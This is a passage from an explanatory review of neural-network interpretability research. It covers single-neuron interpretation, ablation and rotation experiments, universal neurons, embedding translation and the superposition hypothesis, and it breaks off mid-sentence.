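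The effect was clear but incomplete. Some negative reviews included praise, such as "Great little item", possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper prints a few random samples of each kind and gives no measure of how often the change worked. Still, this is a stronger kind of evidence than Karpathy's coloured text, because the researchers changed the unit and saw the output change.

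"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests two reasons why sentiment might have its own unit. First, knowing whether a review is favourable helps to predict much of its wording, so training strongly favours representing it. Second, an LSTM updates each cell with that cell's own forget and input gate values, which may encourage features to line up with single cells. This second reason is the argument for a privileged basis, applied to a different kind of network.

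### Taking the sentiment neuron away

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that sentiment was almost entirely in one unit. They used the published network and trained three classifiers on each of four collections of reviews. One classifier used every unit, one used only the sentiment neuron, and one used every unit except that neuron.

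| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron only | All except the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film review sentences) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews of products | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Removing the neuron never reduced accuracy by more than 0.66 points, and the other units did better than the neuron on all four collections. The slight improvement on the Stanford sentences is too small to establish Donnelly and Roegiest's suggestion that the neuron interferes. But the results do show that the rest of the layer contained enough information to replace the neuron.

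The choice of IMDB also made the neuron look more complete than it was. Using the neuron alone lowered the score by only 0.82 points on IMDB, but by about three points on each collection of shorter texts.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, because 100 units can hold more information than one. Still, 100 units are only about 2.4% of the layer, so information about sentiment must be widely spread. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead removed units one at a time, starting with those with the largest weights, accuracy stayed above the neuron's level until only about 100 units remained.

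Even so, the neuron does not appear to be a fluke, because Donnelly and Roegiest found another strongly predictive unit when they trained the network again. Researchers at Nvidia had already done the same. High values of both new units indicated negative reviews instead of positive ones, but the sign is unimportant because the weights applied to a unit can reverse it.

The meaning of the network's final state is less clear. Radford and colleagues described the neuron as a running estimate of the sentiment at the current point in the text, which can differ from the sentiment of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence. The accuracy of a classifier that used the final values of all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance, while one that used each unit's average over the whole sentence stayed at about 89%. One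 added word did not cause a similar drop on the much longer IMDB reviews, but about ten copies of sentiment words reduced accuracy on them to 50.30%. The final state therefore depends heavily on the latest words, and calling it "the sentiment of the review" overstates what it represents.

### Predicting, causing and carrying

Much of the disagreement about the sentiment neuron disappears if we separate three claims: that a unit predicts a property, that it causes the network to behave accordingly, and that it is the only place where the network stores the property.

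Suppose two units, a and b, are both +1 in favourable reviews and −1 in unfavourable ones, and the network's score for the next word "great" is 2a. Unit b predicts the review's sentiment perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the text, because the score depends only on a. Changing a does affect the text, but a sentiment classifier given both units would be just as accurate without a, because b contains the same information.

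Radford and colleagues' accuracy figures show that the sentiment neuron predicts sentiment, and their generated reviews show that it influences the network's output. Donnelly and Roegiest's results are evidence against the claim that only this neuron carries information about sentiment. They don't show that the network could generate text equally well without the neuron, because the experiment removed it from the classifier's input and left the network intact.

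The other units may have got their information from the sentiment neuron, because what each cell in an LSTM stores depends partly on the previous outputs of the others. If another unit copies the sentiment neuron at every step, holding the neuron at zero inside the network would also remove the information from that unit. Only an experiment that switches the neuron off while the network reads and writes can measure how much the network relies on it, and neither paper reports one.

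### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Even the claim that a unit predicts a property may hold only for the texts used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe finding this problem while looking for readable neurons in BERT. They fed the model 624,712 sentences from four collections and examined those that activated each neuron most.

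The top sentences for neuron 221 from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages used for question answering began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who looked at only one collection could have given the neuron a plausible label, but the label would have depended on the collection.

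To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 random neurons, with each set of ten taken from one of the collections. They didn't know whether a set contained top-scoring or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which have no special role in the network. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

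Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the few sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each come from different clusters.

As an invented example, suppose Quora questions about songs cluster at (5, 2) and those about mathematics at (1, 4), while Wikipedia sentences about dates cluster at (4, −3) and those about geography at (0, 1). The first coordinate is highest for songs in Quora and for dates in Wikipedia. The second is highest for mathematics in Quora and for geography in Wikipedia. Each coordinate seems to have a clear meaning within each collection, although neither represents any of these subjects.

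A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top places. But the illusion persisted when these unusual sentences were removed. Human judgement also contributed to it, since some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

Some directions do show consistent patterns across collections of text. The researchers sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five groups by a neuron's activation, and counted how often words appeared in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became either steadily more common in all four collections as activation rose, or steadily less common in all four. That would almost never happen by chance. The words with the most such trends were mostly common ones, such as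 "is", "can" and "she". These are much less striking than song lyrics, but more likely to reflect something general about the direction.

We can also learn less about neurons from this result than the paper's wording suggests, because the "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a vector that BERT's final layer produces for each sentence. This vector has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect its coordinates to be more readable than random directions. The neurons in BERT's MLP layers are more likely to be readable.

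### Neurons inside transformers

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that one group of neurons may avoid the illusion. These "next-token neurons" each promote one word or word fragment as the next token. Researchers can label them by this effect on the output, without having to find a theme in a list of sentences. The paper also draws its examples from the Pile, a training set made up of many smaller collections, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of them.

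Given what happened with neuron 221, checking a neuron on two collections of text is a weak test. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* acknowledges that the illusion could remain if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of context, such as ordinary prose. Knowing which word a neuron promotes also doesn't show when it does so, or whether other neurons promote the same word.

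By 2026 researchers had not agreed on how readable transformer neurons are, or on whether to look for meanings in neurons at all. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* still counts neurons among the possible features, while the definition of a feature in Barez and colleagues' survey doesn't single them out. The sentiment neuron would probably meet the survey's definition because it predicts sentiment and affects what the network writes, even though many other units also carry information about sentiment.

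## Is the single neuron the right unit to interpret?

Before the BERT study found that random directions look as meaningful as coordinates, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported the same for image networks, whose layers do have a privileged basis, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. If random directions in those layers are as meaningful as neurons, a label such as "dog detector" may describe something about the layer but nothing special about the neuron.

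### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy and colleagues started from the usual way of labelling neurons. They ran images that the network had not seen in training through it and recorded one layer's activations φ(x) for each image x. For neuron i, they picked out the images with the highest values of

φ(x)·e_i

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the dot product is just the neuron's activation. They then replaced e_i with a random vector v, which makes the score a weighted sum of all the layer's activations, and picked out the top images again.

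They did this with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with AlexNet, an influential early network trained on ImageNet. The top digits for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet's top photographs also seemed to belong together, both for neurons and for random directions. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual neurons.

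This is weak evidence, partly because Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of pictures by eye and gave no score. A deeper problem is that a direction's top images show very little about how it responds to other images. Suppose a layer has one neuron that responds only to dogs and another that responds only to cars, and each reaches 10 on its best images. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the best dogs score 8 and the best cars score 6. If there are enough good dog pictures, the top ten will all be dogs, just like the dog neuron's top ten. The response to cars appears only further down the ranking, where a car that scores 6 comes ahead of a dog that activates the dog neuron at 7 and so scores 5.6. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

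### Rotating the axes

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compared whole sets of axes instead of single directions. Other sets of axes should match about as many nameable concepts as the units do if such concepts appear in most directions, but fewer if training lines concepts up with the units.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. At each position in an image, it multiplied the units' activations by a random orthogonal matrix Q. This rotates the space, giving 256 new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the original activations. The network can reverse the rotation before the next layer, so its accuracy stays the same. The paper then scored the new coordinates by their overlap with labelled concepts, as it had scored the units, and counted the distinct concepts that at least one coordinate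 matched.

The count fell by 80%. Partial rotations of the axes caused smaller losses, which grew with the amount of rotation. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues found a significant drop in both an AlexNet trained on scenes and one trained on ImageNet.

The overlap score can detect mixtures that the top images don't show. In the invented example, (0.8, 0.6) would score lower as a dog detector because some of its active regions contain cars. The score still leaves out weak responses, but it compares the strong ones with labels across a large dataset.

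Szegedy and colleagues' pictures show that a direction can have a coherent set of top images without being special, but they don't rule out special directions. The rotation experiment shows that the original axes match nameable concepts much better than random axes do. But random axes are a weak comparison, because in 256 dimensions a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of only about 1/16 and so mixes a great many units. A carefully chosen direction might still match a concept better than any single unit does. The rotated network also works just as well as the original, so the experiment doesn't show that the network needs its concepts to line up with the axes.

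Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network's performance depends on its neuron axes. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinearity instead of after it. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated the process for each following layer in turn. The later layers could have learned to reverse each rotation if the network had no nonlinearities, but here they couldn't, and the error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had been left with untrained random weights. This is better evidence for a privileged basis than the number of readable units because it doesn't depend on human labels, but it doesn't show whether each neuron has a single meaning.

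### Does a network need its selective units?

Even if neurons are easier to label than random directions, the readable ones may not be the ones that matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks: a small one for MNIST, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's average activation for every class, then compared the highest of these, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

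selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with an average activation of 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. Removing selective units did not do clearly more harm than removing others, as it should have if the network relied mainly on them. For MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. For CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less, although most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. The results were similar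 with mutual information, which also gives a unit credit for information about several classes.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that rely heavily on individual units tend to do worse on new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster during ablation than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm performance and that studying them might be misleading.

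But a neuron can be selective for a feature without being selective for a class. A neuron that detects curves can help a network recognise clocks, cups and wheels, so its class selectivity may be low even if it responds only to curves. Early layers contain many such general-purpose neurons, which may explain why the negative correlation came mostly from those layers. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure feature selectivity and don't know whether their results extend to it.

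### The damage to individual classes

The other problem is that the average over all classes can hide serious damage to a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and measured the loss of accuracy for each class. In a classifier with 365 scene classes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

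In another case, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Some of these losses could be due to chance, because each scene class had only 200 test images and the researchers reported the worst result out of 365 classes. So they repeated the test with random directions: they rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did. If information about each class were spread evenly over the space, removing a random direction would have done as much damage as removing a unit.

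Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit did tend to reduce accuracy more in the class it affected most. They also trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's overlap with labelled concepts. It was right for 38.7% of the units in two networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The labels therefore give some information about what a unit contributes, as well as what activates it.

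How much a network relies on individual units also depends on how it was trained. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, spread the information about each class over more units in the layer where the researchers applied it. It also left far fewer readable units there, and overall accuracy was two points lower.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training instead of ablating units. They point out that ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units, and that it can make a unit look unimportant if other units carry the same information. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need class-selective units and sometimes did better without them. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity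 is important for learning in the first few passes through the data. A finished network can therefore depend on its bed unit even if different training could have produced an equally good network without one.

### Matching neurons across image networks

If neurons are the natural units of a network, separate training runs should produce the same ones, but the runs might represent the same information along different axes if only the space the neurons span matters.

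Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the AlexNet type on ImageNet from different random weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.6% and 58.9%. The researchers then measured how closely each unit's activations correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

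| Convolutional layer | Units without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A missing match doesn't necessarily mean the second network lacks the information. Suppose a unit in one network is an equal mixture of five uncorrelated units in the other, all with the same variance. Its correlation with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so it has no match by this standard, even though the five units together predict it exactly.

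Li and colleagues looked for such groups by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, they settled on a compromise that used an average of 4.7 units per prediction and had an average error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units gave an error of 0.392, almost as low as the 0.372 without the penalty. These small groups seem to span the same subspace in both networks, but with different axes. For example, one network might use six units to represent the range of human faces, and another might use five.

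This supports something between one neuron per feature and a code spread over the whole layer, but only in the first two layers. In layers three to five, predictions were poor even with every unit available, and the researchers did not know why. The networks may have learned different things in these layers, or a weighted sum may be too simple to relate them.

Brown and colleagues found little sign that trained networks converge on the same axes. With neurons paired as well as possible, making the networks wider hardly improved the match. Except among the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. When networks shared the same first two blocks of layers, kept fixed during training, their later neurons were much more alike. A layer's axes therefore depend partly on what happened to form in earlier layers.

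By contrast, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of image networks align better than expected by chance, even between networks with different designs and training datasets. Both findings can be true, since two networks may share more neurons than expected by chance and still differ in most of them.

### The few neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar test on the MLP neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used five versions of the model that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens of text. They calculated the neuron's excess correlation by averaging these four correlations and subtracting the average they got after randomly rotating the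 other models' layers. If a neuron's best matches averaged 0.75, and 0.15 after rotation, its excess correlation would be 0.60.

The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, an arbitrary threshold. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, met this standard. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The models compared with each other had the same design and training data, so models that differed more would probably share even fewer neurons.

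The universal neurons were often easy to interpret. Some responded to tokens beginning with a particular letter, with at least one such neuron for 18 of the 26 letters. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text. These neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect if each detected something specific. Before the nonlinearity, the values of most other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated influences would tend to.

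Some neurons are easier to understand by their effects than by what activates them. One made the model less likely to predict years, and another affected the confidence of its predictions. Fixing the second neuron at high values made the next-token probabilities more even but changed their ranking little.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training. They appeared early, and more than 80% were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the model's loss.

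Gurnee and colleagues take the small number of universal neurons as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But their test only detects one-to-one matches, so it would miss small groups of neurons like those Li and colleagues found. The axes of language models also aren't entirely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared them with the axes of other language models, human brain scans and linguistic features. In each case, the original axes aligned better than randomly rotated ones.

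### Translating whole spaces

Two models can also share a structure without sharing any axes. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. They trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert one model's vectors into another's without giving it both models' vectors for the same passage.

The translator was trained on a million vectors from each model, made from different passages. Small networks convert both kinds of vector into a shared space and back out again. As in a GAN, a second set of networks is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the overall distribution of real vectors. Matching the distribution wouldn't put each passage in the right place, so training also requires that translating a vector to the other model's space and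 back returns roughly the original. Finally, training requires passages to keep the same similarities to one another. In an experiment with one pair of models, removing this last requirement made the translator fail completely.

To test their translator, vec2vec, Jha and colleagues looked for the vector closest to each translation among the target model's vectors for 8,192 passages. Between models built on different underlying networks, the closest vector belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. This accuracy is more informative than the average cosine similarity to the right vector, which was between 0.74 and 0.92 for all pairs. For one pair, a simpler method had an average cosine of 0.85 but got no passages right, while vec2vec had an average of 0.87 and got 95% right.

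Training was unstable, so the researchers trained each translator several times and kept the best run. The translators also worked less well on text unlike their training data. On medical records, the accuracy of translation between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For translation to or from CLIP, which also learned from images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

Jha and colleagues interpret their results as strong evidence for a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. After correcting for similarity that comes merely from models' width and depth, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds little evidence that their overall geometry converges, but the same inputs are still neighbours in different models. For example, "dog" might be the closest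 word to "cat" in two models, but at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove evidence of wider convergence, so the question remains open.

None of this is evidence that neurons are the right unit, because rotating all the vectors from one model would leave their distances and neighbours the same, and a translator could learn to undo the rotation. It also doesn't show that particular properties have directions, because vec2vec is nonlinear and can turn a straight line in one space into a curve in the other.

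### Neurons, directions or neither

The best evidence for interpreting single neurons comes from rotation experiments. Random axes match far fewer concepts than neurons do, later layers can't undo a rotation made before the nonlinearity, and removing a random direction damages individual classes less than removing a unit does. The few neurons that recur across versions of GPT-2 also support studying neurons one at a time, as long as we don't assume the rest work the same way.

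The small groups of units in the early layers of Li and colleagues' networks are better evidence for directions. When two networks divide the same subspace differently among their neurons, a direction within it can represent the same property in both, even if neither has a neuron for that property. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that researchers can often find combinations of neurons that encode a single feature, even when the individual neurons respond to several unrelated things.

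Szegedy and colleagues' pictures don't favour either neurons or directions, because the images that activate a neuron or direction most strongly are a poor test of both. Morcos and colleagues' results count against using class selectivity to choose which neurons to study, but they don't show that directions are a better choice. The translations between embedding spaces concern the arrangement of whole texts, which doesn't depend on any particular axes.

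*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that directions also have a problem in nonlinear networks, because making an activation vector longer leaves its direction unchanged but can switch neurons in later layers on or off. Suppose a later neuron subtracts 3 from the strength of a feature and then applies ReLU. It outputs 0 when the strength is 2 and 1 when the strength is 4, even though the direction is the same.

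## How did neurons with mixed responses lead to the idea of superposition?

Some neurons respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common. Interpretability researchers call them polysemantic, after words with several meanings. Neuroscientists have long discussed similar cells in the brain and call the phenomenon mixed selectivity.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* traces the idea in machine learning back to Nguyen and colleagues (2016), who described "multifaceted" neurons that respond to several types of input. These types can be related, as when a neuron responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, but Nguyen and colleagues also included an example in which they were unrelated. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) showed a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. They took such mixtures as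 a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a pattern common to all three, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a shared shape, such as a slight resemblance between headlights and eyes.

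Such neurons make it hard to work out a network's calculations from its weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Mixed neurons seem to be especially common in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. For only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, did the explanation account for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. The others aren't necessarily all mixed, since some may have no pattern and some may need a longer explanation.

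### The car detector and the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues also found a clue to how mixed neurons arise. A neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, although one would expect it to have its own car detector, perhaps a better one.

The network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others, so an inability to tell cars from dogs doesn't explain the mixed neurons. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the network needs many neurons for dog features. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still determine which of them is present.

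A small invented example shows how. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature activates a different pair of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so there is room for six features. Dogs activate neurons 1 and 2, cars activate neurons 1 and 3, and so on. Every neuron responds to three features, so all four are polysemantic. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cars by computing

ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 3 − 1)

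A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A dog gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and each of the other four features also gives 0. The scheme fails when features occur together. If a dog appears with the feature that uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, and the detectors for all six features output 1.

The observation in InceptionV1 is good evidence that the network mixes a feature it had already isolated, but weaker evidence that the mixing serves a purpose. Olah and colleagues called the mixing "in some sense, deliberate", but they did not show that the next layer was short of neurons. That layer's weights also started at random, so the car signal could have ended up on dog neurons partly by chance.

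### An activation function that discourages mixing

If mixing saves space, preventing it should make a network perform worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested a way to prevent it in language models at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with much larger shares for larger numbers. Each activation is multiplied by its share, so a neuron's output falls as the other neurons' activations rise. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron keeps almost all its strength. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long, so a feature spread over several neurons is weakened much more.

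On its own, the change made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, the new models matched ordinary ones to within about 5% of model size.

Some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They called the neuron interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share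 was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. That is a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

The extra LayerNorm accounts for part of the improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function fell about halfway between the other two models.

LayerNorm also partly defeats the purpose of the new function. It gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), so it restores a feature that softmax has shrunk. It also cancels the division inside softmax that makes the neurons compete, so that division changes the activations researchers inspect but not what later layers receive.

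Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that some features were still spread over many neurons, hidden in weak activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. After LayerNorm, far more of the neuron's weak activations were for unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm. But the result fits the suspicion that the new function had hidden some of the mixing without removing it.

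The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have the same meaning at low ones, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for networks designed to make the strongest activations readable.

### From five observations to a hypothesis

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published three months later, Elhage and colleagues set out the superposition hypothesis in full. They started from five findings, which support different steps of the argument:

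| Observation | Step it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings have directions for properties such as gender | Features are directions | Offsets for the same relation are only partly parallel |
| Arithmetic also works on the inputs of image generators | Features are directions in other kinds of network too | Researchers judged a few sets of pictures by eye |
| Some neurons respond to things people can name | People can understand features one at a time, and some features line up with neurons | Many labels rest on a neuron's strongest responses |
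| Similar neurons appear in different networks | Features reflect the data or task, not one training run | Most neurons have no close counterpart |
| Other neurons respond to unrelated mixtures | Some features don't line up with neurons | Mixtures can have several causes |

Under the superposition hypothesis, two opposing pressures explain why some neurons are easy to interpret and others aren't. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. But a network with more useful features than neurons can reduce its errors by letting features overlap, so that they no longer line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that such a network approximates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

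The idea that a network has more features than dimensions is a reasonable guess, but none of the five observations shows it. A language model could use facts about millions of people, places and phrases, and its layers have only thousands of neurons. But nobody had counted the features it actually represents, and the count depends on the definition of "feature", which researchers still dispute. If the guess is right, we would expect neurons with mixed responses, but other causes could produce them too.

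### How many directions fit in a space?

The guess can be right only if a layer has room for extra features. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more if they are allowed to overlap a little.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a limit known as the Welch bound. For d directions in m dimensions, with d larger than m, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, of at least

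√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which is a large overlap. For 200 directions in 100 dimensions, it is only 0.07, and for 10,000 directions in the same space it is still below 0.1. No arrangement can have less overlap than the bound, but an arrangement that reaches it may not exist.

Random directions show how much room there really is. Take vectors of 1,000 coordinates and choose each coordinate as +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. For any two of these vectors, the cosine is the number of coordinates where they agree minus the number where they disagree, divided by 1,000. It can go beyond 0.2 or −0.2 only if they agree in more than 600 places or fewer than 400, which is as unlikely as getting that many heads in 1,000 tosses. A standard inequality puts the chance below

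2·e^(−1,000 × 0.2² / 2) = 2·e^(−20)

or about four in a billion. Among N vectors there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²·e^(−20). This is at most one if N is e^10, or about 22,000. A space of 1,000 dimensions therefore has room for at least 22,000 directions with every pair between 78 and 102 degrees apart. With 2,000 dimensions, the same calculation gives e^20, or about 485 million. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions.

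### Why it matters that features are rare

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. If ten other features are active at full strength, the errors they add partly cancel and typically total about 0.1, compared with a true reading of 1. If a thousand are active, the error is about as large as the true reading. The hypothesis therefore also requires features to be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. This is plausible for many features, since most sentences don't mention a cat or contain computer code.

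Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network stores the first minus the second. The result is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. ReLU can separate these two cases, but if both features are present, they cancel and the network misses both. If each is independently present in 5% of inputs, both are present in only 0.25%, and the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.005. If the network instead stored one feature perfectly and always treated the other as absent, the error would be 0.05, ten times as large. The advantage of sharing disappears if each feature is present half the time.

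Without the nonlinear function, the best readout can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can do badly even though the information is there.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a simplified network and finds that features share neurons only when extra capacity would reduce the network's errors equally for each of them. Even when there are too few dimensions for every feature, one that matters much more than the others can have its own neuron, which may be why both readable and mixed neurons exist.

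Elhage and colleagues' other mathematical argument comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has numbers. In general this is impossible, because many different signals give the same measurements. It often becomes possible if most of the numbers in the signal are zero. For d possible features of which at most k are active, the number of measurements needed is roughly proportional to

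k·log(d/k)

With a million possible features and ten active at a time, this comes to about 115 times a constant that depends on the method. A layer with far fewer than a million neurons could therefore hold enough information to identify the active features.

But a network may not be able to use all that information. The guarantee relies on an optimisation procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of the measurements, while the next layer of a network takes dot products and applies a simple nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues note that for a single linear map to work for every combination of active features, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of k, rather than in proportion to k. Compressed sensing shows that a layer can store many more features than it has neurons, but the layer must be wider for the next layer to read them in one step.

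### Other causes of mixed neurons

Features can also be perpendicular to one another without lining up with individual neurons. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature, because there are more features than axes. The random rotations that Bau and colleagues tried can't distinguish these two explanations for mixed responses, since only a carefully chosen rotation would separate the features.

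A nonlinear function on each neuron should discourage mixed responses, but training doesn't always find the best solution. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that two rare features seldom appear together, so a network performs almost as well when the same neuron responds to both. Sparsity can therefore produce mixed neurons even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

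Some calculations also require mixing. A small network can multiply two numbers by using

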